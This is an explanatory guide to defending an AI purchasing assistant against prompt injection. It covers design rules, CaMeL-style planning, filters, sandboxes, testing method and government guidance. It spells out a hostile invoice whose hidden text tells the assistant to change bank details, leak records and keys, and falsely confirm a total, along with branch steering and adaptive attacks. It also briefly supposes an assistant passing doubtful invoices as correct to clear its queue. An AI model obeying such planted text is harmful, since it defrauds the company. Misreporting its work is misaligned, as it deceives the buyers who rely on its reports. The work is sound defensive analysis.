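The database password improves least, because it still opens records on every supplier and doesn't expire. The manufacturer should change it regularly and set the database to accept it only from the assistant's machine. A thief could still use it to alter phone numbers, which might help in a later fraud if the accounts department called the number on file to confirm a change of bank details. The accounts department should therefore keep its own list of numbers that the assistant can't change.

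## Limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do

Someone who hijacks the assistant with a hostile invoice could change a supplier's phone number, just as a thief with the assistant's database password could. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine what it may do there. Attackers hijacked every model in the Gray Swan competition at least once, so the manufacturer should assume that a hostile invoice will eventually succeed, and should limit the harm it can do.

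### Meta's Rule of Two

The assistant reads mail from strangers, holds supplier records and can send email, so malicious instructions in an invoice could make it leak those records even if every tool works as intended. The manufacturer therefore has to restrict how the tools can be used together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

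- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by altering a record, or communicate externally.

Simon Willison's three dangerous capabilities concern data theft. Meta's rule also covers attacks in which no data has to leave the company, such as an invoice that gets an agent to change bank account details.

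The purchasing assistant has all three properties. Meta suggests several ways to remove one from an email agent. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, but an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. It could work without private data, but the purchasing assistant would have no orders to compare with the invoices. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which suits the purchasing assistant best.

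As an exception to the rule, an agent may have all three properties if a person, or another reliable check, approves its actions. It may also start a new session with an empty context, or make a one-way switch, such as browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A new session helps only if none of the hostile text reaches it. For example, the agent could pass on only an order number and a total, which can't contain the instruction the way a written summary of the invoice could.

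An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels any two together "Safe". An agent with A and C can send spam in the company's name, and one with A and B can give the buyer a false answer. Meta itself says that the rule doesn't replace least privilege and doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation. The security vendor Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

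The rule works well as a quick check on a design, but it doesn't specify how much a company must restrict a property before it counts as removed. Meta treats an agent that can email only trusted recipients as lacking property C, even though an attacker may have taken over a trusted recipient's mailbox.

### Trained resistance and filters

A company can choose a model that its developer trained to resist injections, filter what the model reads, use a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions, or set limits outside the model. Much of the evidence on these defences comes from a test set introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office software, Slack, travel booking and online banking, which are paired with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text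 file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible elsewhere.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes. It measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. A language model does not do the scoring because an injection might fool it too.

Training can make a model much harder to hijack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases from an expanded version of AgentDojo against five models with no added defence. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the zero may reflect the particular attacks in the set.

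A filter deletes or flags text that looks like an instruction before the model reads it. Lighter versions mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. These methods are easy to add to an existing workflow, but an attacker can keep rewriting the injection to get past them. In the test set *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for instance, one program analyzes why an attempt failed and another uses that analysis to write the next one.

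Filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found that filters that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through many more rewritten ones, though the number varied by model. Two of the filters also removed text the agent needed, which cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that its filter held up against attacks adapted by hand. Some automated attacks still succeeded by appearing to be a necessary step in the user's task.

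Specially trained models have the same weakness. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including one such model, failed against up to half of the adaptive attacks. That test used small models, so the figure may not apply to the strongest current models.

How the buyer words a request also matters. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An injection then doesn't need to look like a command, because the user has already told the agent to carry out every item on the list. A specific request such as "Check invoice 4471 against its order" is safer than "deal with this morning's post".

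### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets a model read hostile text but gives that model no tools. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an email to a colleague. In the purchasing assistant, a buyer might ask it to email the ball-bearing supplier and confirm the total on this morning's invoice:

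1. A *planning model* receives the buyer's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and the contact address, and emails a question to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined model* without tools. That model returns the total and the address, and the interpreter stores them without showing them to the planning model.
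4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values calculated from the invoice inherit its label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses and this one came from the invoice, the interpreter refuses or asks the buyer.

A hidden instruction to change a bank account has no effect here because the program contains no such call. But the invoice could still supply a false contact address even though the plan is fixed in advance, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy.

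The planning model still reads the tool descriptions, and a poisoned description would reach it as trusted text, so the manufacturer would have to keep comparing tool lists with their approved copies. The design does help when a workflow spans several countries, because the quarantined model can be smaller and run on the user's own machine, as Willison notes. The host in Singapore could then receive the buyer's request without the invoice.

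### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that in the original tests the defence stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests support the security claim much better than the performance claim.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full test set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A competitor may not have set CaMeL up as well as its own developers would. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and that it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

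Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the policies' effect on task completion from that of the fixed plan. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

They also sorted the 144 banking attacks by what each one needed. In 97, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan is generally enough to stop them. The other 47 could succeed within a legitimate plan, and only labels and policies can stop those. A company that adopts the plan without the policies can therefore keep doing more of its ordinary work, but it loses protection against about a third of these attacks.

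The planning model must write a program before it knows what the tools will return, so the agent may fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better models may reduce the loss. The researchers also had to document the exact form of every tool's output, which the Brazilian volunteer may never have done for the supplier-database server.

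### What later work fixed and what it could not

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents can be unsafe together even if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained a planted instruction, and another sent messages. The coordinating agent pasted the database text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

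The fix sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On the 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. On the industrial tasks, the fix lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

The fix depends on every agent running compatible software, which the manufacturer can't require of its Japanese supplier. The manufacturer should treat everything the supplier's agent returns as untrusted and allow only predefined fields, such as price and delivery date, into its own workflow.

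Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program starts with a flag set to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can't write the program could exploit this only if the program happened to be structured this way, so the gap probably weakens CaMeL's guarantee more than its everyday protection.

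Their own system tracks such cases with rules they proved correct by computer. It also lets a plan explicitly approve an untrusted value for a particular use. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, the system completed 36 of 48 runs with its protection on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. The system can't use labels to distinguish a genuine bill from a false one, since both come from the same untrusted source. It can only block every payment based on a file or allow them all. Garby and colleagues note similar limits in four independent systems. The manufacturer has the same problem when a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, and a better plan won't help it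 check whether the letter is true.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs. A company could write a rule that no plan may change a supplier's record without an approval step first. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps and the planning model tries again. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step, but the checker simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

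Agents that operate websites by clicking are harder to protect because the planning model can't predict what each page will show and has to write branches for many possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. They also identified *branch steering*, in which an attacker uses false content to send the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the plan already instructs the agent to click.

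A programmer can avoid much of the planning overhead in a narrow workflow. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) covers a paper on simpler designs that deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An invoice check follows the same few steps every day, so a programmer at the manufacturer could write the plan once and use a model only to extract the fields.

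### Limits outside the model

Sandboxes, network rules and spending limits apply no matter what the model has read. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked responses before delivery. This result doesn't carry over to every kind of harm, because it is much easier to write an exact rule that catches a known secret than one that catches a false phone number.

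A sandbox for the invoice script should contain the invoice and the script's own files, but no login keys or access tokens. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant run a command there, there is little data for an attacker to steal. But the sandbox won't stop a harmful request that goes through an approved tool, such as a valid update to the supplier database.

Restricting outgoing connections to a short list of addresses keeps a script from uploading files to an unlisted server. The script could still send data to others through a form or comment box on a permitted website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that can also limit which operations and values each branch of a plan may use. Separate programs check every web request and MCP call before it is sent.

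Branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of the comparable cases against a two-model design without COBRA's limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attack cases in the full test and kept 97% of that design's performance on ordinary tasks, though that design had already lost some usefulness by planning in advance. The test counted an attack as successful only if it broke one of COBRA's limits, so the result does not include harm done within those limits.

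A spending limit matters once an agent can commit money. If the manufacturer let the assistant accept quotations of up to €2,000 each, a hijacked assistant could accept 30 of them and commit €60,000. A daily limit of €10,000 would cap the loss at €10,000 a day, or €30,000 if nobody noticed for three days. The ordering system has to enforce this limit, because a hijacked assistant could ignore one in its written instructions. A similar cap on model use would limit the bill if a hostile document caused the assistant to make endless tool calls.

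The manufacturer can also make mistakes easier to undo. Its database can keep the old value of every field, delay changes to phone numbers until the next working day, and archive records before deleting them. Sent email can't be recalled reliably, so the most the manufacturer can do there is hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. These measures help only if somebody checks the changes before the delay runs out.

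### When to ask a person

Approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, commit money, send private data to a new recipient or change a detail that other controls rely on. It works poorly for routine reading. In the invoice check, the assistant searches the mailbox, loads the skill, runs the script and looks up the order. If each step needed approval, 20 invoices a day would produce 400 requests in a five-day week. If only changes to contact details needed approval, and suppliers made three a week, the buyer would have only those three to consider.

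Willison argues that people who face constant requests start approving everything. He notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings as one way its rule can fail. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't measure how often people approve harmful actions.

There is better evidence that users switch approval off. They had done so in most of the Codex sessions that passed through the researchers' poorly protected model routers. Those users had chosen an unusual and risky service, so the proportion may be lower among other users.

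An approval request also has to show what the person is approving, which the approval window in the WhatsApp demonstration did not do. For a change of phone number, ordinary software should display the old number, the new number and the document the new one came from, without a model-written summary. The buyer should then confirm the change by calling a number the company already had.

### One hostile invoice, with each limit added

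Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to process this morning's invoice from the bearing supplier and update the supplier's contact details if they have changed. The order was for €4,800, but the invoice charges €48,000. White text on the page contains five instructions for the assistant: replace the supplier's bank account, email all supplier records to an outside address, run a command that uploads the server's login keys, replace the supplier's phone number, and report that the total matches the order.

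With the original broad permissions and no other limits, the script extracts the hidden text and the harness adds it to the context. The model proposes four valid calls, the harness carries them out, and the buyer reads that everything matches. The accounts department then pays the attacker €48,000. Anyone who calls the number on file to check the new account will reach the attacker.

The manufacturer could add limits in this order, starting with those that don't depend on a model:

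| Limit added | What it stops | What the invoice can still do | Work it prevents or delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database account that can't change bank details | The new bank account | Send records, run the command, change the phone number, hide the false total | Accounts staff enter genuine changes by hand |
| Email only to listed suppliers | The email to the outside address | Send records to a listed supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls | A request to a new supplier waits until a buyer adds the address |
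| Sandbox with a short list of outgoing addresses | The theft of login keys | Change the phone number, hide the false total, misuse listed mailboxes | A skill that needs a new online service fails until an administrator permits it |
| Plan written before any model reads the invoice | Every call missing from the plan, including email to a listed supplier | Change the phone number, because the buyer asked for updates; hide the false total | The assistant can't adapt to a note that the order spans two invoices |
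| Source labels and a policy check | Automatic use of a phone number from the invoice | Hide the false total, or get a careless buyer to approve the number | Every genuine contact change waits for a buyer |
| Approval after a call to a known number | The false phone number, if the buyer really calls | Hide the false total | A few minutes for each change |

The first three limits prevent the most expensive harms and barely change the daily invoice check, so the manufacturer should add them before it considers CaMeL. If it then uses a plan that a programmer has written for invoice checks, it also gets most of the benefit of the fourth limit.

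None of the six prevents the false total. The quarantined model may return €4,800 by following instructions in the hidden text, and the interpreter will correctly find that this amount matches the order. The accounts department's payment software should therefore check the payment amount against the order itself, using a figure that the assistant did not supply.

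## Testing the assembled workflow

The manufacturer's limits protect the purchasing assistant only if they work on the machines where it runs. An administrator may have forgotten to remove an old database permission, or the harness may send some emails without going through the approval step. Testing each part separately can miss such mistakes, and harm can also come from parts that all work correctly. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the tool that leaked the chats was genuine and did what its author intended.

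A model can also behave very differently in different harnesses. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the same attack succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. A company that chose the model for its coding result and then used it to click through web pages would be much less safe than it expected.

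The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for more tests of the applications people actually use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms, similarly notes that connecting a model to existing data and software adds places where something can fail. However, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results have more sources of variation as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents. The manufacturer will need detailed logs to trace a failure to its cause.

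The test copy should have the same model version, host, harness, tool servers, skill and permissions as the live assistant, and receive invoices in the same languages. Only the data and the recipients should be fake. The testers can use mailboxes they control, login keys that don't give access to anything, and a copy of the supplier database with invented records.

### The test procedure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government AI institutes, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start and to match real conditions as far as practical. The guidance excludes agents and adversarial testing, but this advice applies to them as well. For the purchasing assistant, the procedure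 could be:

1. **State the harms to rule out.** The hostile invoice attempted five: a new bank account, supplier records sent to an outsider, stolen login keys, a new phone number, and a false report that the total matches the order. Write down what would count as each, such as a changed field in the database.
2. **Check that the test can detect each harm.** Switch the limits off in the test copy and cause each harm once, by hand if necessary. Otherwise a clean result might mean only that the attack was broken.
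3. **Place hostile content at each entry point.** The assistant has at least six: the invoice PDF, the text of an email, a note in a supplier record, a tool description, a tool's error message, and a reply from the Japanese supplier's agent.
4. **Repeat each attack.** Vary the wording and language, and have someone who knows the defences rewrite the attacks that fail.
5. **Record both harm and completed work.** An assistant that refused every invoice would cause none of these harms, but it would be useless.
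6. **Test again after any component changes.** This includes a new model version at the host.

Five harms at six entry points make 30 combinations. With ten attempts at each, the full test has 300 runs and would take ten hours at two minutes per run. The manufacturer can start with one run per combination, which would take an hour. This follows advice from France's AI evaluation institute, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), to begin with a light test and know which decision the result will inform. The one-hour test also suits urgent security fixes, with the full test to follow.

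Testers can check some limits without running the model. For example, a tester can log in with the assistant's database account and try to change a bank account number. The database applies the same permission rule every time, so one attempt at each forbidden action is better evidence that the limit works than hundreds of hostile invoices that the model might ignore.

### How to read an attack success rate

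An attack success rate often gives the chance that a single attempt works. Someone who can send a new invoice every day has many attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

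Real attempts are not independent, because the result of one changes the odds for the next. Suppose that 1% of attacks always work on a certain model and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a test by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repetition probably helped less than that because some attacks or scenarios were much harder than others. An attacker who rewrites the attack after each failure can do better than independent attempts would.

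The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude when every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so after 300 failures a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The upper limit at that confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 60 attempts without a success support only a claim of "below 5%".

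### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, showed how much a test result depends on the tester's effort. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking, on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, Slack and banking tasks.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks the testers had not used. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the details of a company's set-up.

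In another experiment, the testers gave the attacker five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. It would have been almost 100% if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

The average also hid large differences between attacks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, but it seldom completed the ransom attack. The manufacturer should therefore report its five harms separately. If every attempt to steal login keys failed, a single average could make frequent changes to phone numbers look like a small problem.

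### Results for models released in 2026

Developers now publish hijacking results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder, TechFeed and TechRepublic:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
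| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer test | 0.5% with one attempt, 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer test | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in outside content | 3.77% |

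The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 75. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote the direct attacks. A malicious invoice is an indirect attack, so the manufacturer should use the higher figure.

Opus 4.8 also has two very different single-attempt results. VentureBeat reports that the 7.03% came from an attacking program that adapts to the model. TechFeed describes Gray Swan's newer test as a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The tasks differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but adaptation is still a good reason not to rely on the lower number.

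Opus 5 appears to be an improvement, since its attack success rate after 15 attempts was less than half that of Opus 4.8 on the same test. The zero calls for more caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic claims near immunity for the model in its own software, and a customer with a different harness may lack some of the protection. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and none of the scenarios involved the manufacturer's email server.

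Safeguards can matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's earlier tests of its Chrome extension, attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of cases with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the agent encountered. Another developer may count them differently, which is one reason not to rank models from different companies by their system cards.

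Anthropic built the newer Gray Swan test with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, according to TechFeed, but Anthropic itself published the results for its own model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more independent. Neither source can replace a test of the manufacturer's own workflow.

### The international joint exercise

Nine members of the international network tested agents together in 2025: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the main purpose as learning how to test agents rather than ranking models.

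To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website containing a malicious instruction. The rest were ambiguous, such as a request to send information to a person who shared a name with someone else. People judged whether each run was safe.

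The larger model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Not every failure involved harm, because refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure, as did some technical errors. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. A single pass rate therefore combines problems that a buyer would fix in different ways.

English did slightly better overall, but no language was consistently safer across models and types of task. In Farsi, both models sometimes appeared to resist planted instructions better than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at using the tools needed to carry out those instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The manufacturer should therefore compare the work the assistant completes in German, English and Japanese before deciding that it is safer in one of them.

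The exercise also tested whether two other models could replace the human judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of runs and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. The purchasing assistant's testers can avoid most of this problem by using ordinary code to check the database and sent mail. If they use a model to judge written answers, they should compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones, as the network's guidance recommends.

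Seah and colleagues report other problems of method:

- Some simulated tools did not work like the real ones. A fake GitHub search, for example, rejected common search terms.
- Some agents realised they were in a simulation, which may have changed what they did.
- The testers ran each model only once in each language, so chance could explain small differences.

In the cybersecurity tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models up to ten times on each of 119 hacking exercises. In one set of 79, about half the exercises were solved in some attempts but not in others, so a single run would have given a misleading result for many of them. Faults in the test environment, such as a wrong file name given to the agent in one exercise, may have affected 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's.

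In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later joint exercise as of November 2026. They also note that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, while Kenya contributed tasks and annotations but has no documented role in running them. Someone who only supplies test questions may not be able to repeat the test, so the manufacturer should let its outside reviewer run the assistant directly. According to UK AISI, the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, but the manufacturer can't put off testing until it is published.

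### What a passed test supports

If the assistant passes, the manufacturer can claim that this version withstood these attacks on the test dates. The 300 runs include 60 for each harm. If none of those 60 attacks succeeds, that suggests a success rate below 5% for similar attacks, assuming the attempts are independent. The result doesn't cover untried attacks or a hidden trigger in the model.

An attack success rate just below 5% is too high for a harm as serious as a redirected payment. Even at 1%, an attacker who sent 20 independent invoices would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.01% per attempt, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 runs with no successful attack. Testing directly whether the database refuses the request takes much less work.

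### Acceptance criteria for the purchasing assistant

The right pass marks depend on the use. AI Verify Foundation notes that people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical tool than in a customer service chatbot. For the purchasing assistant, these would be reasonable:

| Requirement | Pass mark | How a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested version is the live one | The model version, host, harness, skill hash, tool lists and permissions match | Compare the test record with the live systems |
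| The assistant can't change bank details | The database refuses every attempt | Try it with the assistant's account on the test copy |
| The assistant can't email strangers | The mail provider refuses every unlisted address | Try an address the reviewer controls |
| Keys and records stay private | No planted key or other supplier's record leaves in any hostile run | Search the traffic and mail logs for the planted values |
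| A buyer approves each new phone number | No change without a recorded approval in any hostile run | Compare the database history with the approvals |
| A false total doesn't cause a payment | The payment software stops all 20 test invoices that exceed their orders | Submit another such invoice |
| The assistant does its job | It handles at least 190 of 200 old invoices correctly, and completes the buyer's request in 90% of hostile runs | Score a random sample again |
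| The results are current | No component has changed since the last full test, except for an urgent fix that passed the one-hour test | Compare the dates |

The testers should also record how often the assistant reports a false total, but this rate needs no pass mark as long as the payment software catches every false total. If the software misses any, the assistant should not go into use.

The reviewer needs the full list of attacks, the settings, the number of attempts and every failure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand and trust a result. The manufacturer should share the attack texts only in confidence, because an attacker could reuse them.

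The reviewer should also write at least 30 new attacks, one for each combination, and keep them secret from the people who built the defences. If one succeeds, the manufacturer should fix the cause and repeat the test with different attacks, because reusing the old ones might show only that somebody had blocked those particular sentences.

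## Meeting the security requirements of several governments

The manufacturer doesn't need a government's permission to switch on the purchasing assistant, but European law imposes duties on some of the companies behind it. Several governments have also published advice that a customer or an insurer could use to judge whether the manufacturer was careless.

### Which rules are binding, and for whom

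A binding law states who must comply and, unlike guidance, sets penalties for those who don't. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a software maker can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover.

Security guidance can be mandatory for government bodies but optional for private companies. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an Australian advisory that requires government bodies to fix basic security before they buy the most advanced AI models. Private companies do not have to follow it unless a government customer writes it into a contract.

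The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides security work by role. Model developers assess general risks and keep improving their defences against prompt injection. Deployers, the organisations that use the agents, handle sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs. Companies that supply tools and harnesses form a separate group. The forum represents large model developers, which have an interest in leaving the firmest controls to their customers. The split is still reasonable, because only the German manufacturer can decide what its database account may change.

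### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published their guidance on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example in the purchasing assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | The database account can change bank details |
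| Design and configuration | A component nobody vetted gets broad rights, or the system checks permissions only at start-up | The harness keeps using a permission that an administrator withdrew last week |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | The assistant marks doubtful invoices as correct to clear the queue |
| Structural | An error or attack spreads between connected agents and tools | A false price from the supplier's agent ends up in an order |
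| Accountability | Nobody can work out which part caused an action | The log records a new phone number but not the invoice it came from |

The five categories overlap, and one malicious invoice could involve them all. They work best as a checklist. The agencies illustrate them with invented scenarios, so the list doesn't show which risk is most common.

For third-party components, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more than a registry and a list of approved tools. They warn about tools that load new packages while running, and about attackers who publish tools under names similar to genuine ones. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies want plain descriptions in a standard format. They recommend separate roles for the parts that read, coordinate and act, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. In the purchasing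 assistant, the part that reads an invoice could not then update a supplier record.

The agencies address each part of the guidance to developers, vendors or operators, and the advice on third-party components is mainly for developers and vendors. The manufacturer chose the model, the harness and the tools and joined them itself, so it is a developer as well as an operator. This advice therefore applies to it, though it might skip it if it sees itself only as a user of AI. The agencies do not list marketplaces among the intended readers.

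The agencies' strictest recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define either term, though they suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Elsewhere they recommend *beginning* with low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's independence in stages. They also describe having several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations followed the strictest recommendation literally.

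Australia's own later statements do not settle the question. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to balance innovation with security, and recommended monitoring agents and having a way to halt them. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk limit, but in advice for individuals.

On a strict reading, the purchasing assistant fails the test even with reduced permissions, because it handles supplier contacts and prices that the manufacturer wouldn't publish. On a looser reading, comparing invoices with orders is low-risk once the assistant can't change bank details or commit money. The looser reading makes more sense here, but the manufacturer should record its reasons for choosing it. It can't rely on good evaluation results alone, because the agencies consider current agent evaluations too immature for reliable validation.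 They also advise considering simpler automation first, which supports using a fixed, programmer-written plan for invoice checks.

### Australia's guidance on harnesses

Australia published two easily confused pieces on harnesses in 2026. The July update from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is mostly about using AI to find and fix software flaws. It reports that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the results of the best models. Attackers can get the same results this way, so restricting access to the strongest models would not keep this capability from them.

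The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* presents the September guidance as a way to understand how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* states the agency's position in its headline and reports that the agency urges harness controls. If prompt injection has no complete fix, choosing a better model can't replace limits in the harness, the database and the mail service.

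### Singapore's framework and NIST's draft

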